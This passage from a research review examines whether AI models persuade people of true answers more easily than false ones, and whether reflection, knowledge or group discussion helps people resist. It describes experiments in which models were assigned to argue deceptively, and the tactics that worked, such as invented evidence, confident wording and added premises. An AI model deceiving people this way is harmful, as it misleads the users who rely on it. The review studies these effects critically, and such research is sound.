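This pattern may explain why Costello and colleagues found no truth advantage in their first two experiments. They kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, so no one was more than halfway from "uncertain" to certain. On Jones and colleagues' scale, where 0% means completely unsure, halfway to certain is 50% confidence, and the truth advantage almost disappears at that level. The comparison is rough because the two scales are worded differently.

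Confidence isn't a dependable defence, though. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. The questions were deliberately misleading, so people would do better on most subjects. Still, people can't tell from feeling certain whether they are resisting a falsehood or the truth.

These analyses were exploratory, and the estimates in the table depend on the statistical model. The planned tests in the first experiment found no truth advantage. If anything, the AI did slightly better in final conversations when arguing for false answers (82%) than for true ones (76%). But for those conversations the researchers had chosen the answers each participant was least confident about, where a truth advantage should be hardest to find.

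### Where does the advantage come from?

Instead of a conversation, some participants in the third experiment got a hint that named an answer as correct but gave no reasons. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the advisor adopted its answer during the first four questions, when nobody told them whether that answer was right.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
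| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

True answers were no more persuasive than false ones when given as hints, so people didn't simply find them more believable once someone pointed them out. True answers had an advantage only when the AI had to give reasons and answer questions. An advisor arguing for the truth in these conversations had also been right before, but its record probably had little effect because participants didn't know about it.

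Some of truth's advantage came from the AI conceding. GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when arguing for a true one. On the sourdough problem, it conceded 54% of the time when arguing for the false answer, presumably because anyone who works through the doubling can see that the jar is half full the day before it is full. Leaving out conversations with concessions weakens the evidence for an overall truth advantage (p = 0.053), but not the evidence that the advantage grows with confidence.

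Newer models may be less likely to concede. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that caused the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of conversations about false answers to the remaining questions.

Jones and colleagues also point out that the true answers were the ones the AI would have given if asked directly. The advantage might therefore come from arguing for whatever a model's training inclines it to say. A model that had learned a false answer, or that its developer had trained to favour one, might argue best for that answer.

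### Do people lie less convincingly than AI?

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Here the researchers chose questions on which participants were confident, at about 90% on average, and planned the test of the truth advantage in advance. These are the results for the final conversations:

| Advisor | Persuaded people of true answers | Persuaded people of false answers | Truth advantage |
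|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points (p = 0.001) |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points (p = 0.060) |

Human advisors were clearly more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones, but it is uncertain whether GPT-5 was too. The difference in this advantage between GPT-5 and human advisors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.271), so we can't conclude that the advantage is smaller for GPT-5. GPT-5 was clearly more persuasive overall, and persuaded about as many people of false answers as human advisors did of true ones.

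Human advisors answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them an answer to argue for. Those arguing against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% of the time when it was false. For those arguing for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, too close to distinguish. People seem to find it hard to make a good case for something they think is false, at least when it really is false.

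This weakness in human liars can help listeners, but AI systems may not have it. GPT-5 could usually give the correct answers, yet it still persuaded most people of the false ones.

### Do people learn to distrust an AI that is always wrong?

Even if an AI's false arguments are convincing, people could protect themselves by noticing that it keeps being wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people did this only when someone told them the correct answers. The table shows how often the AI persuaded people in the final conversation, depending on its record in the previous four.

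| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Success was lower in the third experiment because the AI always argued against a correct answer that the participant was very confident about. In both experiments, the differences were large with feedback and not distinguishable from zero without it. Feedback didn't fully protect people. In the first experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on a question they were unsure about.

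People without feedback noticed some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the AI that was always wrong won over 53% of those who disagreed with it, while the AI that was always right won over 83%. But rejecting the wrong AI's earlier claims did not make people more suspicious of its last one. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers without being sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

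Feedback changes how much people trust the advisor, but that doesn't necessarily help them judge its arguments. In the first experiment, the truth advantage was smaller among people whose AI had always been wrong than among those whose AI had been right half the time (p = 0.023 for changes in confidence). People who expect every claim to be false have little reason to consider whether a particular one is true. But this result is weak evidence, because it came from one of many tests in an experiment that found no overall truth advantage.

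### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in those experiments earned nothing extra for being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone. Others took it while chatting with a persuader, either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up experiment tested the model DeepSeek v3, with some different questions.

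Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Persuasion doesn't explain most of this gap, because people who took the quiz alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time.

A better measure is how much each persuader changed people's accuracy compared with taking the quiz alone. The next table gives these changes in percentage points. The last two columns divide them by the number of answers that could have changed. This assumes that truthful persuaders never made anyone's answer worse and deceptive ones never made it better.

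| Persuader | Accuracy when truthful | Accuracy when deceptive | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 | 41% | 22% |
| Paid people | +7.8 | −7.8 | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 | 34% | 23% |

The AI systems did more harm when deceptive than good when truthful (first two columns), even though they were better at persuading people of truths (last two columns). Both results hold because quiz takers started with many more right answers than wrong ones, so lies could do more damage overall even though they succeeded less often. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend questions that about half of people would answer correctly without help.

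The last two columns are closer to what Jones and colleagues measured: how often the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it. By that standard, all three persuaders had a truth advantage of 10 to 19 points. But quiz takers did not answer before the conversation, so nobody knows how sure they were. They may have held their right answers more firmly than their wrong ones.

The AI systems' advantage over people shrank during the quiz. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers did not clearly fall. After people resisted Claude's arguments and kept a correct answer with at least 80% confidence, they followed its advice 61% of the time instead of 73%. There was no such drop when the persuader was a person, so stubbornness alone does not explain it. These quiz takers knew more of the answers than Jones and colleagues'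 participants did, which may have made it easier to notice when the AI was wrong.

Surface cues may explain part of Claude's success. It wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often. Greater use of these words was associated with greater success, but this correlation does not show that they caused it.

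### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

Training methods and prompts that make AI models more persuasive also tend to make their information less accurate, according to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which compared models arguing about political issues. These methods and prompts worked largely by getting models to supply more information. The study also found that making a model stick to accurate claims can make it less persuasive.

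A model that tries to state as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones and make false claims, which doesn't necessarily mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling the model to be accurate hardly weakened its arguments against conspiracy theories, so a model with a good case seems to lose little persuasiveness by being truthful.

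A greater worry is that the truth advantage may shrink as AI systems get better at arguing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert debaters. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the truth advantage was smaller when a more skilful AI argued for a single answer. A skilful persuader may depend less on having the facts on its side, because it can make a good case for almost anything.

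### Why do the results differ?

The listener's confidence probably explains most of the disagreement between the studies. Truth had no clear advantage when Costello and colleagues chose undecided people or when Jones and colleagues chose questions that people were unsure about. Truth did have a clear advantage when people were confident, and apparently also in the quiz, where most people would have been right on their own. People often ask AI systems about things they don't know, so the results for unsure people may be closer to everyday use.

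Whether AI systems persuade people of falsehoods as easily as of truths also depends on the topic. Listeners can work through the sourdough problem for themselves, and the AI often couldn't keep arguing for the false side. An argument about the Kennedy assassination depends on evidence listeners have never seen, which leaves much more room to invent evidence or mislead with true statements.

The effect of paying people is less certain. Jones and colleagues suspect that their unpaid participants were easier to persuade because they had less reason to think hard. Participants who enjoy thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which fits this explanation. But lower motivation could make people more willing to accept both true and false answers, so it may not change the truth advantage. To find out, researchers would have to pay only some participants and ask everyone the same questions.

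The studies also used different models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all released more capable ones since. No study gave several models the same questions and randomly assigned people to each model, so the results can't show whether the truth advantage differs between models.

Liu et al. and Jones et al. told participants not to look anything up, so their results show how an argument can affect people who can check it only against what they already know. This makes it especially important whether people who know more or think more carefully are harder to mislead.

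## Do reflective or knowledgeable people resist false AI arguments?

In one set of experiments, people who enjoy thinking were slightly harder for an AI to persuade. Results for the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and self-rated knowledge are mixed. Resistance protects people only if they resist an AI's false arguments more than its true ones, and most of these experiments did not measure that.

### How an argument differs from a headline

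A headline makes a claim with almost no evidence, so a reader who stops to think has to rely on memory. That works well against far-fetched stories, which analytic thinkers tend to reject. An AI arguing for the same claim can supply evidence and answer the reader's doubts. Suppose a reader is told that a city is adding a sedative to its tap water, and objects that doctors would have noticed. An AI could reply that the dose is too low for ordinary tests to detect, and describe a leaked memo from the water company. The objection was good, but the reader's memory can't help them judge a memo they have never heard of.

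Extra time seems to help people reject headlines that appealed to them at first glance, but it may make a false argument more appealing, because the reader takes in more of the reasons. Thinking harder should favour the truth only if the true argument's advantage over the false one is larger in quality than in surface cues.

Style is probably a weaker clue as well, because an AI can argue for true and false claims in the same voice, whereas false headlines may differ from mainstream ones in tone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared honest and deceptive explanations written by GPT-3 and found no significant difference in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, however, the odds that the AI used mathematics were about 60% lower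 when it argued for a false answer, and it more often granted that the other person had a point. But few people would know to look for these signs.

Knowing the subject should still help people resist false AI arguments. When the AI in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued for a false answer, it made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when it argued for a true one, so someone who knew the subject usually had an error to catch. On subjects such as politics or history, though, it may be easier for an AI to mislead people with true statements alone.

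Unlike a headline, a conversation also gives people a chance to push back. AI systems arguing for a false answer conceded in 11% of conversations with people who initially disagreed, and in 2.6% of conversations with people who initially agreed. If reflective people ask harder questions, they might expose more false arguments. But GPT-5, the newest model in those experiments, never conceded.

### People who enjoy thinking

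Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition in their first three experiments, as one of ten parts of a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. The AI succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, so someone one standard deviation above the average would be about 8 points harder to persuade than someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, people who began with a correct answer were 22 points harder to persuade if they were 90% confident of it than if they were 50% confident.

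Even this modest link is uncertain. Its p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.054 after correction for testing ten traits. The evidence that the AI moved keen thinkers' confidence less was stronger (p = 0.009 after correction). Participants also filled in the questionnaire after their conversations, and those who had just learned that an AI talked them out of a correct answer may have been less inclined to describe themselves as keen thinkers.

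The analysis controlled for whether the AI was arguing for a true or a false answer, so hearing more false arguments doesn't explain why keen thinkers seemed resistant. But the result is a single figure for true and false arguments together, and different patterns of resistance could produce it. The first row of the next table uses the AI's success rates in the conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled to measure the truth advantage. The other rows show hypothetical people whom the AI persuades 3.9 points less often on average. The last column shows how often each person would end up with the right answer if the AI disagreed with them and was right half the time.

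| | Persuaded by true arguments | Persuaded by false arguments | Truth advantage | Ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 81% | 71% | 10 points | 55% |
| Resists all arguments slightly more | 77% | 67% | 10 points | 55% |
| Resists only false arguments more | 81% | 63% | 18 points | 59% |
| Resists only true arguments more | 73% | 71% | 2 points | 51% |

Resisting all arguments slightly more makes no difference to accuracy here, because the AI is wrong as often as it is right. It would make people less accurate if the AI were usually right. For example, if the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, the average person would end up with the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who resists all arguments slightly more. The 3.9-point figure therefore shows that keen thinkers are harder to persuade, but not that they are better at telling true arguments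 from false ones.

### Why didn't expertise help?

Jones and colleagues also asked people to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher in a subject answered more of its questions correctly before talking to the AI, but they were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40 across the three subjects). In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade.

Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may be less useful for resisting persuasion than being willing to think carefully about the argument. That may be right, but their study was not a good test of expertise because it included few experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and most participants were psychology undergraduates.

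The way the researchers chose questions could also hide a benefit of knowledge. Each person had got about half of their discussion questions wrong, and in the first two experiments, the last question was one they felt unsure about. Knowing the answers would normally protect a physicist on most physics questions. This procedure would skip many of those questions and have the physicist discuss one of the few they found difficult. The result is therefore weak evidence of how experts would do across their whole subject.

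### Deceptive explanations of headlines

Danry and colleagues' experiment is closer to the research on headlines, because it added an AI to the usual headline task. Each of 589 Americans judged 20 headlines, in these steps:

1. The participant rates a headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true").
2. An AI gives its verdict. About half the participants see only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE". The rest also see a short explanation by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts are wrong.
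3. The participant can change the rating, and then says how much they know about the topic.

One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". According to the deceptive explanation, the headline was true because the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

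A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Both also lowered belief in true headlines. In a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations were not necessarily better arguments, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't move much further when an honest AI agrees.

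They also tested whether people with higher CRT scores were harder to mislead. For false headlines, the estimated difference per standard deviation of CRT score was 0.13 for bare verdicts and −0.09 for verdicts with explanations. A negative number means that high scorers were misled less. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, nor was either estimate for true headlines. The test was exploratory and used only three CRT problems, so it could have missed a real difference.

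Danry and colleagues say that an AI presented as a fact-checker might "override" the effect of cognitive reflection on how well people judge headlines, but their result doesn't show this. Suppose an analytic reader rates a false headline 1.8, a less analytic reader rates it 2.4, and a deceptive explanation raises both ratings by 1.03 points (0.71 + 0.32). The analytic reader ends at 2.8, still leaning slightly towards "false", while the other ends at 3.4 and leans towards "true". The AI misleads them equally, but the analytic reader still judges the headline more accurately because they started with a lower rating. Analytic thinkers would lose this protection on claims that seemed plausible from the start, because their initial ratings would be no lower than other people's.

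### Knowledge, or a feeling of knowledge?

The 2024 preprint of this research, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, reports that after deceptive explanations, people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more than people who said they knew less (by 0.18 points per standard deviation, p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that the people who said they knew more were overconfident about their ability to evaluate what the AI told them.

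Another possible explanation for this result is that participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback. Someone who finds the feedback convincing is likely to feel better informed, so accepting it could have raised both ratings. The researchers recommend repeating the study with an objective test of knowledge. It would also help to give the test before people see any feedback.

People did respond to one kind of flaw, invalid logic. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its premises, if true, would guarantee its conclusion. Invalid deceptive explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did (p = 0.02). The bus-tour explanation is invalid, since Planned Parenthood could run such a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment in which Dutch students hardly mentioned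 the weak evidence in arguments about an exam.

Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could make them more resistant to false arguments. This might help against careless arguments, but an AI can easily fix a gap in logic by inventing a stronger premise. If it said that Planned Parenthood had issued a press release announcing the event, the conclusion would follow, and only someone who knew or checked the facts could find the error. GPT-3 was also much less capable than the models in later experiments, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

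### Arguments about policy

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, found more signs that reflection and knowledge protect people. The 602 participants each gave an opinion on ten policy questions, such as whether to ban the sale of petrol cars after a set date. For each question, they then read a 250- to 300-word argument written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and gave their opinion again. Five of the arguments supported the participant's view and five opposed it.

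Eight groups of participants each saw arguments built on a different deceptive strategy. People who scored lower on a three-problem CRT changed their opinions more in response to two of the strategies, which Yeo and colleagues call topic manipulation and manipulative framing. People less familiar with a topic were especially swayed by uncertainty exploitation and by information manipulation, which uses falsified evidence.

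Each group had only about 60 people. The researchers examined four traits (cognitive reflection, trust in AI, knowledge of the topic and how much people cared about it), so there were 32 combinations of trait and strategy. Without a correction for so many tests, one or two would look significant by chance. The links are plausible, but details such as which strategies work on whom need replication before anyone relies on them.

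The topics also have no correct answers, so a smaller change of opinion isn't necessarily a better response. An argument may contain a false statistic and still support a sensible policy. A better test of discernment would be whether reflective people discount deceptive arguments more than honest ones. Yeo and colleagues had a control group that saw only factual arguments, which allows this comparison, but that group too had only about 60 people.

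In a smaller study, ten people thought aloud as they read, and they often accepted an argument's overall story even when they distrusted some of its details. Noticing a doubtful figure may therefore do little good if the reader still accepts the conclusion it was meant to support.

The next table brings together the results for people's traits.

| Study | Trait | Topics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
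| Jones and colleagues | Need for cognition | Questions with right answers | Higher scorers slightly harder to persuade |
| Jones and colleagues | Self-rated expertise | Questions with right answers | No overall link with resistance |
| Danry and colleagues | CRT score | News headlines | No clear link with being misled |
| Danry and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge, after feedback | News headlines | More belief in false headlines after deceptive explanations |
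| Yeo and colleagues | CRT score | Policy questions | Lower scorers moved more by two of eight strategies |
| Yeo and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity | Policy questions | Less familiar people moved especially far by two of eight strategies |

The three measures of knowledge all rely on people's own judgment, which is a poor guide to what they know. None of them tests whether someone can recognise that a particular statement is false, which is the most obvious way knowledge should help.

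### Giving up on "I don't know"

Often the best result of careful thought is to realise that one doesn't know the answer, which at least prevents a false belief. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI affects people's willingness to admit this, using five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online because AI models, which learn mostly from text, tend to make up answers about them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

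In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In a repeat with incorrect answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next two experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only for someone more than 50% likely to be right.

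| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with confidence ratings, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Same, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment with reminders of the stakes, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Same, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

AI made people less accurate but much more confident. Without money at stake, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Even with money at stake, people who could use the AI seldom declined to answer, although they would have lost less money by declining every question.

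Money did make people more careful. They asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. Money still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% in the final experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, so the improvement didn't come only from avoiding the AI. Some people must have been able to set the advice aside when they had a reason to, but most still followed it or were wrong for other reasons.

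Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether money made people better at telling good advice from bad or just less trusting. If the AI had been right, replacing "I don't know" with its answer would have been an improvement. Following a tool that is usually right can also be sensible, and participants who didn't remember the film could hardly tell that the advice was wrong, but they had no good reason to be so confident.

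In *Thinking—fast, slow, and artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether the AI was right. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". This happened with and without time pressure, and also when Shaw and Nave paid people to be accurate. More time helps people judge headlines slightly better, but it evidently doesn't stop them from following an AI's wrong answers.

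### Do AI models that reason first resist better?

AI models can also be the audience for an argument. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Some of the models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers could switch this on or off. This comparison is cleaner than one between reflective and unreflective people, because the same model, with the same knowledge, answers both ways.

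Switching reasoning on made models harder to persuade, by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument and 10.4 points when it also sent its chain of reasoning. But the researchers tested only answers that were correct to begin with, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. To find out whether reasoning helps models tell true arguments from false ones or just makes them less likely to change any answer, researchers would also have to start with wrong answers and see whether models correct them when given true arguments.

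The models were also sensitive to surface cues. Persuaders succeeded 46% of the time without their chain of reasoning and 66% with it. The rate was still 62% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, and 71% when they replaced it with the conclusion repeated. The content mattered somewhat, because substituting another model's reasoning about the same question reduced the rate to 32%.

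### What would a decisive study measure?

A decisive study would test whether the truth advantage is larger among people who are more reflective or know more. Before the experiment, researchers would measure how reflective people are and give them an objective test of their knowledge of the relevant subjects. An AI would then argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others. The true and false claims would have to seem equally believable at first. People would say how confident they were before and after the argument, with "I don't know" as an option.

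The study would need roughly 2,400 separate conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in truth advantage between the more and less reflective halves of participants. This assumes that the advantage is 15 points in the more reflective half and 5 points in the less reflective half, and that the AI succeeds about three quarters of the time overall. With 677 conversations, the number Jones and colleagues pooled to measure the overall truth advantage, the difference would have to be about 19 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

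To find out whether thinking or knowledge causes any difference, researchers would also need to vary how long people spend on an argument and teach some of them relevant facts beforehand.

Some of the false arguments should contain faulty reasoning, and others should contain invented facts or leave out relevant ones, because reflection may not help equally against all of them.

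## Does small-group discussion let sound arguments prevail?

Small groups usually settle on the right answer to a problem if one member has it and can show the others why it is right. Few claims in the news can be proved or disproved that way. Even without such proof, discussion has helped people reject some false news claims, but it is unclear whether it works better than counting the votes of people who never spoke to each other.

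### A problem that groups solve and individuals don't

The best case for discussion comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they have to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people choose A and 4, or only A. The correct answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since the rule doesn't say what even numbers must have behind them.

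Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that when Moshman and Geil tested this task in 1998, 70% to 80% of participants solved it after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone.

Groups have an advantage simply because they contain more people, any of whom might find the answer. Suppose each person has a probability p of solving a problem alone, and one solver is always enough to convince the rest. Researchers call this "truth wins". A group of n people then fails only if every member would have failed alone, so it succeeds with probability

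1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of people can solve the problem, a group of five contains at least one solver 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The table compares this benchmark with a majority vote among five people who don't talk to each other.

| Chance that one person is right | Five people, truth wins | Five people, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

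On problems that most people get wrong, groups that vote do worse than individuals, whereas groups whose discussions let truth win do much better. Moshman and Geil's groups even seem to have beaten the truth-wins benchmark. For a group of five to succeed 75% of the time under that benchmark, p would have to be about 24%, which is more than the share of people who solved the task alone, so some groups probably worked out the answer together.

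### Do people follow the argument or the confident person?

Someone with the right answer might persuade a group by giving good reasons or just by sounding sure. Trouche and colleagues ran four experiments to find out which matters more.

They first gave 42 students in Paris the three original CRT problems. After each answer, the student read a short justification from another participant. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and the student switched in 18 of them (45%). In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the tempting wrong one, and nobody switched. The arguments were printed and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious", so readers couldn't tell how sure the writer was.

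The next experiment used a problem about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say there is no way to know. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 39% switched after reading the argument for yes, and those who had been most confident switched about as often as the rest.

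The researchers then changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. There is no way to know, so the argument for "yes" no longer works. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind after reading it. People evidently responded to the argument's logic rather than its wording.

In the third experiment, Swiss students discussed the original problem in groups of three to five. Before the discussion, 22% had the right answer, and afterwards 63% did. All 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them someone else was the most confident member. In five, one student persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. (The researchers had left out one group that rejected the right answer, whose members argued that a widowed person might count as neither married nor unmarried.) Many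 students had understood the argument, since 39% went on to solve two new versions alone.

Hearing reasons seems to be essential. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue for it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiments with AI, hints that named an answer without giving reasons produced no truth advantage.

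People can also learn the right answer without arguing. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, people who took part in competitive auctions based on the selection task learned as much as groups that discussed it. The researchers attribute this to the pooling of information and feedback about payoffs. People who read a false news story seldom get such feedback.

### What makes an answer demonstrable?

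Demonstrability is how easily someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis, who wrote *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (1986), argued that it depends on four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
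3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they hear it.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

The problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick meets all four conditions. A group discussing a false claim that a vaccine contains formaldehyde might meet none of them, even if one member knows the claim is false. Suppose she has no list of the vaccine's ingredients. If she found one, some of the others might distrust the agency that published it, and nobody else would know how to read it. She may also prefer not to start a quarrel.

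The truth-wins benchmark overestimates group success in such cases because it assumes that one solver is enough. If a solver who can't prove the answer needs an ally, the group must contain at least two solvers. When each person has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone, a group of five then succeeds 8% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴), compared with 41% under the benchmark.

The support a group needs may also differ between accepting truths and rejecting errors. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared how well groups of four and sets of four people working separately could discover a rule. The groups recognised correct rules only as well as the second-best of the four individuals, but they rejected implausible rules as well as the best. This makes sense because one counterexample can refute a rule, while no number of examples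 can prove it. It suggests that discussion should be better at exposing falsehoods than at establishing truths.

### When the most confident member is wrong

Confidence has mattered more in some other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

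Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, likewise found that confidence influenced people's preferences during the discussion more than correctness did. One reason was that members who were the only one in their group with the right answer tended to keep quiet if they weren't very sure of it. Some of them may have guessed, and so had no good argument to offer.

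Some groups failed even though their solver hadn't just guessed. Trouche and colleagues' fourth experiment, with 151 French ten-year-olds, included a problem about a stamp collector's purchases and sales. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a solver adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. The solvers' written reasons showed that they had understood the problem. The researchers suggest that some of them found it hard to contradict a confident classmate who had the tempting wrong answer.

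Adults can have similar worries at work. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) quotes the business researcher Nate Meikle, who points out that people may care more about pleasing their boss than being right.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also fail because nobody mentions the most useful facts. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining what each member knows separately.

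Suppose three people are judging a false claim. All of them know the same three facts in its favour, and each knows two facts against it that the others don't. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each fact against halves them. Starting from even odds, each person alone reaches odds of 2³ × (1/2)² = 2, which makes them 67% sure of the claim. If they pooled all nine facts, the odds would be 2³ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/8, and they would be only 11% sure.

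But facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested groups in this situation in 1985, using an imaginary student election, and most groups failed to choose the best candidate.

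A member who does mention a new fact also has to convince the others that it is real. In *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996), groups of four discussed an issue, and some could get written summaries of the facts while they talked. Whether members accepted a fact they hadn't known depended on a combination of factors, including whether someone could use a summary to prove that the fact existed and how familiar the topic was.

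### When everyone already agrees

If all members of a group lean the same way, most of the arguments they hear will support that side, and they may end up with a more extreme view than they started with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It doesn't always happen, and becoming more certain is sometimes justified. Suppose five people each start at even odds and find a separate piece of evidence that makes them 60% sure of a claim. If they pool their evidence, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and they should be 88% sure. But if all five read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 60%.

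Disagreement forces people to defend their reasons, which like-minded groups seldom have to do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to improve performance when group members disagree but share an incentive to do well.

How people express their views also matters. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) had people in online networks judge news together. Exchanging estimates of how likely a story was to be true improved their judgments and eliminated political polarisation over the stories. Exchanging verdicts of "true" or "false" worked less well, perhaps because a verdict doesn't show how unsure the person is.

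### Checking political facts by chat or by vote

Discussion often improves estimates of quantities. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people to estimate figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first individually and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. People who disagree about a number can settle on one in between, which they can't do when deciding whether a claim is true or false.

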